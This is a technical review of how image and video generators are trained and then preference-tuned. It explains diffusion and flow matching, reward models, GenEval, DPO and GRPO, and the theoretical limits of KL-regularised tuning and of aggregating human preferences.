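# Limits of preference-based reinforcement learning for aligning image and video generators

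## How image and video generators are made and tuned to preferences

An image or video generator is a program that turns a written request into a picture or a clip. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images and videos. Since 2023 they have increasingly added a further round, called preference tuning, in which people, or programs used in their place, judge the generator's output, and training shifts it toward the output they prefer. Preference tuning is now a routine way to improve alignment, which in this field means how well an image or video matches the request and the preferences of the people it is for. How far it can improve alignment is an open question. Better judgements and more training may keep bringing generators closer to what people ask for. But training on judgements of finished output may never make generators follow some kinds of request reliably,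 in which case developers will have to build control in from the start, with inputs that fix where an object stands or how a camera moves.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, and both learn by undoing damage. During training the program takes a real image, x_0, and blends it with random noise. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, write the blend as

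x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·noise

where t runs from 0, the clean image, to 1, nothing but noise. A diffusion model receives a noisy image like this and estimates the noise in it (classic diffusion models weight the two ingredients on a somewhat different schedule, but the idea is the same). A flow-matching model estimates a velocity,

v = noise − x_0

which is the direction and speed at which the blend changes as t grows. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error of its estimate as small as possible.

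To make a new image, the program starts at t = 1 with fresh noise and works backwards. It estimates the velocity, subtracts a small multiple of it, and repeats. If the estimate were perfect, subtracting the whole velocity once would be enough, since noise − (noise − x_0) = x_0. But pure noise could have come from any image in the training set, and a network trained on squared error returns something close to the average of those images. The first steps therefore set only the rough layout. Later steps fill in the detail, because less noise is left and fewer images are still possible. Xu and colleagues used 40 steps. Flow matching became popular largely because its paths from noise to data are straighter and so need fewer steps, as the review *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

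Generators usually work on a compressed version of an image rather than its pixels. A 512-by-512 colour image holds 786,432 numbers, so an encoder first compresses it, and a decoder restores the pixels at the end. The design behind Stable Diffusion compresses each side eightfold. Video encoders also compress across time, which makes long clips practical to generate. However, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Generation Models* that this makes fine timing detail less accessible, so precise motion is harder to tune afterwards.

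A text encoder, a second network, turns the words of the request into a list of vectors. In earlier designs, the image network uses these vectors through cross-attention, where each patch of the image draws on the words most relevant to it. In Stable Diffusion 3 and many later models, the text and image representations update each other. Text encoders have also grown larger. Ideogram 4, one of the two open models tuned in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), encodes its prompts with an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model, a chatbot-like model that accepts pictures as well as text. Many commercial systems also rewrite short prompts into long ones before passing them to the generator. Wu, Yang and colleagues observe that quality on short prompts often depends more on this rewriter than on the size of the generator.

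Even so, the prompt alone exerts a rather weak pull, and nearly every system strengthens it with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method. During training they removed the condition (here, the prompt) at random from some examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with it and without it. At each generation step the program then combines two estimates:

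guided estimate = (1 + w)·(estimate with prompt) − w·(estimate without prompt)

At w = 0 this is the ordinary estimate. A larger w exaggerates whatever the prompt changes, so images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) includes plots in which guided samples bunch in the centre of the data. This loss of variety occurs before any preference tuning begins. Generators also come to depend on guidance. When Xu and colleagues left it out of their preference training, the reward scores kept rising while the model gradually lost the ability to produce styles and well-known faces.

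### One prompt, three failures

Given the prompt "a cup left of an umbrella", an image generator starts from pure noise. Over the first few steps, two blurred masses appear, and their positions are mostly fixed from then on. The handle, ribs, fabric and lighting appear in later steps.

An image generator may draw the requested objects but put them in the wrong places. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow-matching model, to generate 32 images from a prompt that specified the positions of a cup and an umbrella. None was correct. The prompt was one of 31 position prompts on which the model failed every time. In a larger set of samples from those prompts, the model drew both objects 28% of the time, but it arranged them as asked in only 5% of the images that contained both.

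An image can have the correct layout and follow its prompt but still contain a malformed object, such as a cup with two handles or an umbrella whose shaft misses its canopy. *Lens* (2026), which describes an image model built to train with little compute, reports that the base model (the generator before preference tuning) follows prompts strictly but still produces visual artifacts. The developers added reinforcement learning on 8,406 prompts to reduce these artifacts.

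Both objects can also be well formed and in the right places while the picture looks like an advertisement when the user wanted a snapshot. The prompt doesn't mention style, so the generator has to choose one. Whether it chose correctly depends on the user, so it can't be judged from the image alone.

A video can fail in more ways than an image. The cup has to remain the same cup from frame to frame and stay on the left while the camera moves. Something should also happen in the video, but Li and colleagues note that untuned video models tend to produce static scenes, because small movements leave less room for visible errors.

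The original training objective does little to prevent faults such as a swapped layout, a crooked handle or garish light. It measures squared error over the whole image, without weighting each fault by how much a person would mind it. Li and colleagues describe this as optimising for "data likelihood rather than *human utility*", and preference tuning adds the missing weighting.

### From judgements to rewards

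The raw material is usually the preference pair: two outputs for one prompt, one of them marked as better. To turn many such marks into a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each output a reward r and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An image has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with the same reward, a 73% chance if its reward is one point higher, and an 88% chance if it is two points higher. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns the reward, r. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log P(winner beats loser), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible (Liu, Shao et al., *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, 2024).

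The formula depends only on the difference between two images' rewards, so comparisons alone can show that one image is better than another, but not that either is good. The formula also gives each image a single reward for all raters. If half the raters prefer snapshots and half prefer advertisements, the fitted rewards come out equal, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

Some developers have moved away from pairwise comparisons for the first of these reasons. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs and another on absolute ratings from 1 to 5, tuned a generator with each, and preferred the images from the second. Their evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures, and the two datasets' annotators followed different instructions, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Their final system uses only absolute ratings, with separate reward models for prompt matching, aesthetics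 and portraits. It standardises each reward across the images for one prompt so that none dominates because of its wider numerical range.

A model can also act as the judge, even if it was not trained on human ratings. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a vision-language model scores each candidate along nine dimensions. Other rewards are closer to measurements. An object detector can locate the cup and the umbrella and compare their positions, and a text-recognition program can compare the letters on a painted sign with those in the request. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026) describes an intermediate form for pictures with several subjects, in which a language model splits the task into separate questions before training, a smaller verifier model answers them for every new image, and the answers are combined into one reward. Such checks are hard to dispute where they apply, but they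 apply much more readily to layout, number and spelling than to a crooked handle, and hardly at all to taste.

### GenEval

GenEval, the best-known set of programmed checks, has served as both a benchmark and a training reward. In *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) filled templates with 80 everyday object types and 11 basic colours to write 553 short prompts, each testing one of six skills.

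| Skill | Prompts | Form of the request | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of A | A is present |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of A and B | both are present |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of two, three or four As | the number of As found |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of A in a given colour | the colour of A |
| Position | 100 | a photo of A above, below, left of or right of B | the centres of the two boxes |
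| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of A in one colour and B in another | the colour of each object |

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises. To check "a cup left of an umbrella", the program compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them, so that overlapping objects do not count. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, greys the background and passes the result to an image classifier. An image is correct only if it matches every element of the request. The generator produces four images per prompt, and the final score is the average across the six skills.

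Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with human annotators on 1,200 images. It agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore, an older measure that reduces the match between prompt and image to a single similarity score, reached 80% agreement overall but trailed GenEval by 22 points on counting. Of the three failures above, GenEval catches the wrong layout. It ignores style, and it detects a malformed object only when the deformity confuses the object detector. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it can count people but not their fingers.

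In 2023 the best open model scored 0.61 overall on GenEval, and none got more than 15% of position prompts right. One of them, IF-XL, tended to put the first-named object on the left whatever the prompt said, so it would have placed the cup and umbrella correctly only by accident. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later model, scores 0.63 before preference tuning. It scores 0.95 after reinforcement learning with GenEval's checks as the reward, but that score comes from the same kind of check it was trained on.

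### From 2023 to a standard stage

Work on tuning image models with human feedback began with modest aims. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) collected yes-or-no ratings from people on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, using prompts that asked for a certain colour, background or number of objects. It trained a reward model on these ratings, then fine-tuned the generator on images weighted by their predicted reward.

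Two methods that used reinforcement learning proper, DDPO and DPOK, followed the same year. Both treated each denoising step as a decision and the finished image as the outcome that earns the reward. DPOK added a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's output distribution moves away from the base model's. Preference datasets also grew. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites a method from this period that used 137,000 expert comparisons. Then Diffusion-DPO adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO) from language models. It uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred image relative to the rejected one, measured against the base model. Stability AI used it on the large versions of Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024.

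Flow-matching models were difficult to train with reinforcement learning because they usually sample deterministically once the starting noise and prompt are fixed, while policy-gradient training needs a probability for each step. In 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO addressed this by adding noise at every step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. Both build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also came from language models. GRPO scores a group of images for the same prompt and trains the model to make those above the group's average more likely.

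The tuning stage has become standard. Wu, Yang and colleagues reviewed ten technical reports on image models released between April 2025 and April 2026 and found the same four stages in all of them: pre-training, continued training on cleaner data, supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, and reinforcement learning. In these reports, "reinforcement learning" usually covers DPO as well as GRPO. The algorithms used in this last stage are still changing, and the reviewers counted at least seven variants of GRPO within a year.

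Preference tuning raised the Elo rating of Xu and colleagues' model from 1115 to 1193 in a public arena where users vote between two anonymous images. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, so the 78-point difference means that the tuned model should win about 61% of votes against its own base, a real but moderate gain. On Qwen-Image-Bench, an automated benchmark, the same tuning added 2.6 points to a base score of 55.2, while the strongest model tested, GPT Image 2, scored 64.7.

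### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Preference-tuning methods fall into two families. The first, which includes Diffusion-DPO, trains on a fixed collection of preference pairs. This saves compute because the generator doesn't have to produce images during training, and the pairs can come from any source, including other generators. The second is reinforcement learning on fresh samples. The current generator produces a group of images, a reward function scores them, and an update shifts the generator toward the better ones, then the cycle repeats. This takes a lot of compute because every update requires new images, but the feedback always applies to the generator's current behavior. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using both methods because of this tradeoff, with DPO for large-scale training and GRPO for a small final refinement.

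The distinction is not sharp, because *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* runs DPO on fresh samples. The generator produces a group of images, a judge model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scored images become the next training pair. Training a four-billion-parameter generator this way took one day on eight GPUs.

For the cup and the umbrella, the source of the images matters more than the algorithm. A fixed set of pairs can contain a correct picture from another generator, or a photograph. In reinforcement learning, the generator has to produce a correct picture itself before the reward can favour one. If all its attempts at a prompt fail in the same way, the reward can't favour any of them over the others. Before training starts, Xu and colleagues discard prompts whose samples all score about the same.

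## What a preference objective can change in theory

The objective used in most preference tuning limits how much tuning can change a model, even with a perfect algorithm and unlimited samples. When every attempt at a prompt fails, more samples or a better algorithm may therefore not be enough. The proof is short, but it rests on assumptions that real training violates, so the limit is less strict in practice.

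### The best trade between reward and drift

Most methods try to raise the average reward without moving the generator far from the base model:

objective = average reward − β · KL(p, p_base)

Here p_base(x) is the probability that the base model generates image x for a given prompt, and p(x) is the tuned model's probability. KL(p, p_base), the KL divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p_base(x)) over the images the tuned model generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

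To find the best possible p, define a new distribution

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β·log(p*(x)/p_base(x)) + β·log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

objective = β·log Z − β·KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this solution for language models, and *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) gives it for image diffusion models. DPO is derived from the same optimum, so the result covers tuning on fixed preference pairs as well as reinforcement learning.

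The optimum, p*(x), is the base distribution, p_base(x), with each probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If p_base(x) is zero, p*(x) is zero too, however high the reward. Because exp(r/β) is never zero, an unwanted image that the base model can produce becomes rarer but not impossible. Two images with equal rewards keep their old proportions. If the base model generates advertisements nine times as often as snapshots and both get the same reward, the ideal tuned model keeps that ratio.

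### A worked example

If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, tuning multiplies the odds of success (the chance of a correct image divided by the chance of a wrong one) by exp(1/β). Raising a success rate from 16% to 94% takes the odds from 0.19 to 15.7, a factor of about 82, which corresponds to β = 0.227. The middle column of the table applies the same factor to other prompts. The last column shows the success rate from drawing 16 images from the untuned base model and keeping a correct one if there is one.

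| Base success rate | Optimum with odds multiplied by 82 | Best of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 45% | 15% |
| 16% | 94% | 94% |
| 50% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

The 0.1% prompt stays low because the penalty for raising it further would outweigh the added reward. Raising it to 94% would require a KL divergence of about 6.3 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). At β = 0.227, the penalty would be 1.4, which is more than the maximum reward. Raising the 16% prompt to 94% requires only 1.5 nats, for a penalty of 0.34.

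However, this ceiling depends entirely on β. Lowering β from 0.227 to 0.104 raises the factor from 82 to more than 15,000, and the optimum for the 0.1% prompt then also becomes 94%. Only the top row of the table is the same for every β.

### Choosing the best of N

The last column is an example of best-of-N: draw N outputs and keep the one that a picker, which may be a person or a program, prefers. It changes no weights, but it does change the distribution of images that a user sees. For N = 16 the divergence of that distribution from the base model is at most

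log N − (N − 1)/N = 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.8 nats

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although earlier papers on language models had treated it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As N grows, the picker nearly always selects the good one, and the divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.69, while the expression keeps growing. The expression is close to exact when every output is very unlikely and candidates never tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the bound to a wider class of models, including diffusion models.

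With a 0-or-1 reward, best-of-N on a single prompt gives the same distribution as the optimum above for some value of β, but that value varies from prompt to prompt. Taking the best of 16 samples multiplies the odds of success by about 80 when the base rate is 16%, but by only about 16 when it is 0.1%, because N draws can't multiply a success rate by more than N. When successes are rare, tuning can in principle raise the success rate far more than selecting from a modest number of samples.

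Reinforcement learning improves reward less per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the two methods on language models, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples produced a divergence of only about 10 nats from the starting model, and reinforcement learning needed much more for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase this divergence without affecting the reward, so a large KL divergence doesn't show that tuning has taught the model much.

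### Why the formula is not a firm ceiling

The penalty in real training may be small or absent. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a method for flow-matching models, sums a KL term over the denoising steps and weights the sum by a coefficient β that may be zero. At β = 0, the base distribution no longer appears in the objective, so an image that the base model never generates counts as much as any other image with the same reward. The base model then influences the result only because training starts from its weights and learns from samples that the generator can produce.

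How much the penalty matters is unsettled. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. But *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that, with a suitable penalty, an image generator reached the same high reward as without one and kept its image quality, though training took longer. This second finding is more relevant here because it comes from an image generator and covers quality and variety as well as reward.

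Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence kept rising throughout reinforcement learning, and that without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When a developer stops such a run, the odds may not have risen by the same factor on every prompt.

Probabilities of exactly zero are also rare. The sampler in *Flow-GRPO* draws the result of each denoising step from a Gaussian distribution, which gives every possible result a nonzero probability density. In practice, "never" means too rarely to turn up during training. Even a prompt with a true success rate of 5% has about a one in five chance of failing 32 times in a row, as the cup and umbrella did.

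Rewards can also give credit for partial success. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval-style prompts, an image with three cups received a reward of 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For prompts about position, part of the reward was for the right objects and the rest for the right arrangement. A prompt with no fully correct samples can still provide a training signal, because some failures score higher than others.

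The derivation's most important departure from practice is that it treats each prompt separately, as if the generator could change its images for one prompt without affecting the others. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on "a dog left of a chair" can change what it draws for "a cup left of an umbrella". *Flow-GRPO* gives evidence that this happens. It raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95% on test prompts that were kept out of training and so received no rewards. It also removed training prompts that differed from a test prompt only in the order of the objects. The training prompts still came from the same templates as the test prompts, so the result shows transfer between closely related prompts.

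Because of this transfer, the tuned model may start to succeed on a prompt where the base model always fails, and the formula can't rule this out. Transfer can also do harm, as when training on one skill weakens another. The formula still gives reason to expect that tuning will improve results more easily on prompts where the base model occasionally succeeds than on prompts where it almost never does. Measurements on the prompts that the base model missed can show how well this holds.

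### When majorities go in a circle

So far, we have taken the reward as given. When it has to represent the tastes of many people, there is another limit, which remains even if every rater is careful and makes no errors.

A snapshot, an advertisement and a watercolour could all show the cup and umbrella correctly. Three equally large groups of people might rank them as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
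|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snapshot | advertisement | watercolour |
| 2 | advertisement | watercolour | snapshot |
| 3 | watercolour | snapshot | advertisement |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the snapshot to the advertisement, groups 1 and 2 prefer the advertisement to the watercolour, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the watercolour to the snapshot. Each majority is two thirds. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to rank the snapshot above the advertisement, the advertisement above the watercolour, and the watercolour above the snapshot. This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, a reward can match all the majorities if and only if they contain no such cycle.

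Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69. The three gaps in the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three pictures the same reward.

A more capable reward model doesn't necessarily help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) points out that a crude model that represents a watercolour and a snapshot identically can't capture the cycle. As a model learns to distinguish more outputs, it loses less information but has more contradictory comparisons to fit. In the paper's tests on synthetic preferences and on ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The same tradeoff applies to DPO.

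How often cycles matter is less clear. Liu, Long and colleagues estimated that, for three outputs, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also proved that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of outputs grows. The proof assumes that each person's ranking is a random draw from a distribution in which no output is overwhelmingly popular. Real people's tastes may agree far more, and a cycle among three almost equally good pictures does little harm.

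### Training towards a Nash equilibrium

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the single reward with a preference model that takes two outputs and estimates how often people choose the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences because it does not place all outputs on one scale. It defines a game between two generators, each optimized to win as many comparisons as possible. In a Nash equilibrium, neither generator can raise its win rate by changing only its own output, so an equilibrium generator wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. With a KL penalty added, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

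Suppose instead that group 1 is 34% of the population and groups 2 and 3 are 33% each. The snapshot now gets a slightly higher reward than the other two pictures. With a negligible KL penalty, the generator that maximizes this reward produces only snapshots, although 66% of people prefer the watercolour to the snapshot. The Nash solution produces the snapshot 34% of the time, the advertisement 32% and the watercolour 34%. If the group sizes change by a percentage point, these shares change only slightly, whereas reward training may switch entirely to a different picture.

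The early evidence was modest. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text, and a large language model judge chose the summaries of one of their Nash-trained models over those of a reward-trained one in about 60% of comparisons. They said the experiment was not meant to show which method is better, because the preference and reward models might differ in quality. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that much of the theory works directly with probabilities rather than network weights, and that simple self-play may be unstable under more realistic conditions.

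*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image generators. For each prompt, the current generator produces eight images, five automatic scorers rank them, and the images with the best and worst average rank become a training pair. The update resembles DPO, except that it measures improvement against a blend of the base model and the generator's previous version. The ideal update still multiplies existing probabilities, so an image with zero probability stays at zero.

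On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two older open models, the Nash method beat the untuned generator in 73% to 79% of comparisons, averaged over the five scorers. That was 1.5 to 5 points more than DPO on fresh samples. The scorers that judged the results had also supplied the training pairs. On CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, the Nash method did slightly worse than DPO when tuning SDXL.

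These gains provide little evidence about preference cycles, because each image's average rank is a single number, which always puts the eight images for a prompt in a consistent order. When Hu and colleagues removed the previous version from the blend, their method became ordinary DPO on fresh samples. The improvement therefore came from the moving point of comparison, and the experiment didn't test whether Nash training copes better with people who disagree.

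Even a perfect Nash solution would not tailor outputs to individual taste. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, with a negligible KL penalty, the solution mixes several outputs only if no output is preferred by a majority over each of the others. If 51% of people want a snapshot and 49% want an advertisement, everyone gets snapshots. In the three-way example, everyone gets the mixture, and each person sees their favourite only about a third of the time.

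*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how far preference-based methods can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. Nash training has the best worst-case guarantee, and reward models and DPO can do much worse. But no method can avoid some loss, because comparisons reveal too little about how strongly people feel. Suppose people choose an image worth 1 to them over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and each person supplies one comparison. For some populations, every method then delivers only about 40% of the possible average satisfaction. A high average can also leave a minority with pictures it dislikes. A generator that receives only the prompt has to draw from the same distribution of images for everyone who types it. To do better, it needs information about the user, or the user needs a way to specify the style.

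## Training on pairs of images

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model because it uses the formula for the ideal tuned model in reverse. Solved for the reward, the formula gives β·log(p*(x)/p_base(x)) plus a term that is the same for every image of a prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards. Putting the model in training, p, in place of the ideal p* leaves a loss that contains nothing but probabilities:

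loss = −log σ( β·log(p(x_w)/p_base(x_w)) − β·log(p(x_l)/p_base(x_l)) )

Here x_w is the preferred image, x_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A language model can compute p(x) by multiplying the probabilities of successive words, but a diffusion model can't do this because many denoising paths can end in the same image, and p(x) is the total probability of all those paths.

### From likelihoods to denoising errors

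*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the two approximations Diffusion-DPO uses to get around this. The log-probability of a whole denoising path is a sum over its steps, so the loss contains −log σ of an average over steps. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that applying it to each step and then averaging gives a value at least as large. Training can therefore minimize an upper bound on the loss using one randomly chosen step at a time.

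The second approximation replaces each step's log-probability with a denoising error. Each step is Gaussian, so its log-probability falls as the squared error of the model's estimate rises. The quantity that stands in for the log-likelihood ratio is then the improvement over the base model,

s(x) = (base model's squared error on x) − (tuned model's squared error on x)

One training step on a pair of cup-and-umbrella pictures goes like this:

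1. Pick a noise level t at random and add that much noise to both pictures.
2. Run the model in training and a frozen copy of the base model on both noisy pictures, which gives four squared errors.
3. Subtract to get the improvement on the preferred picture, s(x_w), and on the rejected one, s(x_l).
4. Adjust the weights of the model in training to lower the loss

loss = −log σ( k·[s(x_w) − s(x_l)] )

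*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the factor k as β·T·ω, where T is the number of denoising steps and ω is a weight for the noise level. For a flow-matching model, the error in the velocity replaces the error in the noise.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both improvements are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls when the trained model improves more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. Each step uses a single noise level and a single draw of noise, so it gives only a rough estimate of the average improvement that the theory requires.

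### What training on pairs has achieved

In the original 2023 evaluation, human raters preferred images from SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO to those from the untuned model. The training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection in which people chose between two images for the same prompt. Its second version holds more than 800,000 pairs.

Automated checks show a narrower gain. Wang and colleagues report that Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's overall GenEval score from 55% to 57%. The score on prompts for two objects rose from 71% to 81%, but the score on prompts that specify objects' relative positions stayed at 11%. Training on Pick-a-Pic did not teach SDXL to follow these position instructions, even though fixed pairs can include layouts that the model never generates.

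More recent models may have less to gain from general-purpose pairs. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, on about 33,000 pairs. Plain Diffusion-DPO barely changed the model's automatic preference scores or its GenEval score, which went from 0.89 to 0.88.

Pairs that target one fault can be much more effective. For *Diffusion-APO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 19,000 human-labelled pairs of videos, each with one clean and one distorted clip, and used them to tune a version of the open video model Wan2.1. Human evaluators found distortions in 21% of the base model's videos, 15% after tuning with Diffusion-DPO, and 8% after tuning with Diffusion-APO. Diffusion-APO is a variant that concentrates training near the noise levels the sampler uses when it generates a video.

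### When both errors rise

The loss depends only on the difference between two improvements, so it can fall while the model gets worse at both images. Suppose that the error on the preferred picture rises by 0.01 and the error on the rejected one by 0.05. The improvements are −0.01 and −0.05, and their difference is

−0.01 − (−0.05) = +0.04

With k = 50, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. It would drop by the same amount if the error on the preferred picture fell by 0.04 and the error on the other picture stayed the same. In the first case, however, the model has become worse at denoising the picture that people chose.

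When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, both errors gradually rose while the margin between them widened. With long training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts. In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, whose videos eventually broke up into a grid-like blur.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred sample. *Beyond Reward Margin* (Xu, Kai and colleagues, 2025) analyses it for video models by working out how one update on a pair changes the probability of any other sample. The change depends on the strength of the update and on how similar the other sample is to those in the pair. The strength is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), where the margin is the quantity inside σ in the loss. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 in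 the example above, and close to zero for a pair that the model already separates well. Similarity matters because an update on one video also moves the model's predictions for videos that resemble it.

Close pairs are dangerous because the update is strong when the model can hardly tell two videos apart, and it affects both in nearly the same way. Lowering the likelihood of the rejected video therefore also lowers that of the preferred one. If the model separates the videos easily, the update shrinks and the preferred video's likelihood stops rising. Xu, Kai and colleagues call this second case displacement too, although "stalled learning" would be a better name for it.

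They also argue that the loss pushes harder against the rejected video than it pulls towards the preferred one. This argument is less convincing. It holds for the probability ratios themselves, but denoising errors approximate the logarithms of those ratios, and on that scale the push and pull are equal.

It is unclear how much harm displacement does. Xu, Kai and colleagues tested VideoDPO, an existing adaptation of DPO to video, on two video models. They tracked the probabilities of preferred and rejected videos in only one, VideoCrafter2, and both fell. Yet across the two models, VideoDPO beat the untuned version on 15 of 16 automatic scores. Their own method pushes less hard against the rejected video when a pair is close and concentrates on the preferred video when the margin is wide. It did better than VideoDPO on all 16 scores, though six of them came from VideoAlign, the automatic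 scorer they had also used to choose the training pairs.

The two errors do not always rise, because a loss that constrains only the difference between them lets both drift up or down together. In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with D3PO, a relative of Diffusion-DPO that uses the model's own samples, and found that the rejected images became steadily more likely.

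The repair by Fu and colleagues acts on each update. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions in which a change of weights raises each error fastest. An update that lowers the preferred error and raises the rejected one, with a factor λ on the second part, changes the preferred error by about

−η·(‖g_w‖² − λ·g_w·g_l)

where η is the learning rate. If g_w·g_l is zero or negative, raising the rejected error does the preferred image no harm, and λ can stay at 1. If it is positive, λ must not exceed ‖g_w‖²/(g_w·g_l). With ‖g_w‖² = 1 and g_w·g_l = 2, for instance, the push against the rejected image has to shrink by half.

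Computing these gradients in full made training 72% slower, so Fu and colleagues instead estimate λ from the network's outputs, which takes almost no extra computation. The estimate needs a safety margin set by hand, and the guarantee holds only for small steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, images from the safeguarded version beat those from plain Diffusion-DPO in 68% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scorers. The gains on SDXL were smaller.

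Du and colleagues use a more direct remedy, adding the ordinary training loss on the preferred video to penalize any increase in the model's error on it. Human evaluators judged the resulting videos better than plain DPO's in 262 cases and worse in 129, with 104 ties.

### One label for every noise level

People compare finished images, but Diffusion-DPO applies their preference at every noise level. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People would generally prefer the image with the better layout, even though the cat's leg in that image has merged with the dog's body. Their preference gives the model the correct training signal at high noise, where the layout takes shape, but at low noise, where the model settles details such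 as the leg, it trains the model towards the malformed version.

The order can also flip when an image won on its fine detail but follows the prompt less well, because heavy noise hides the detail and leaves the worse layout. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how common such conflicts are in Pick-a-Pic. Nearly half of the winning images scored lower than the losers on an automatic measure of aesthetics, and about 40% scored lower on CLIP's measure of prompt match. More than 70% scored lower on at least one of the two. The scorers make mistakes, so these figures are inexact, but they suggest that most winning images are worse than the losers in some respect.

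Liang and colleagues' method, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), compares candidates at each denoising step instead of applying the final images' label to earlier steps. It draws several candidates for the next step from the same noisy image. A preference model that takes the noise level into account picks the best and the worst, which become the training pair. The next step then starts from a randomly chosen candidate. Because both images in a pair come from the same noisy image, they have nearly the same layout and differ mainly in detail.

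On SDXL, SPO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36, compared with 6.02 for Diffusion-DPO. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it did little for prompt following, and SDXL's overall GenEval score stayed at 55%. SPO also needs random denoising steps. Flow-matching models did not offer these in 2024, but the noise-adding samplers introduced since then should remove that obstacle.

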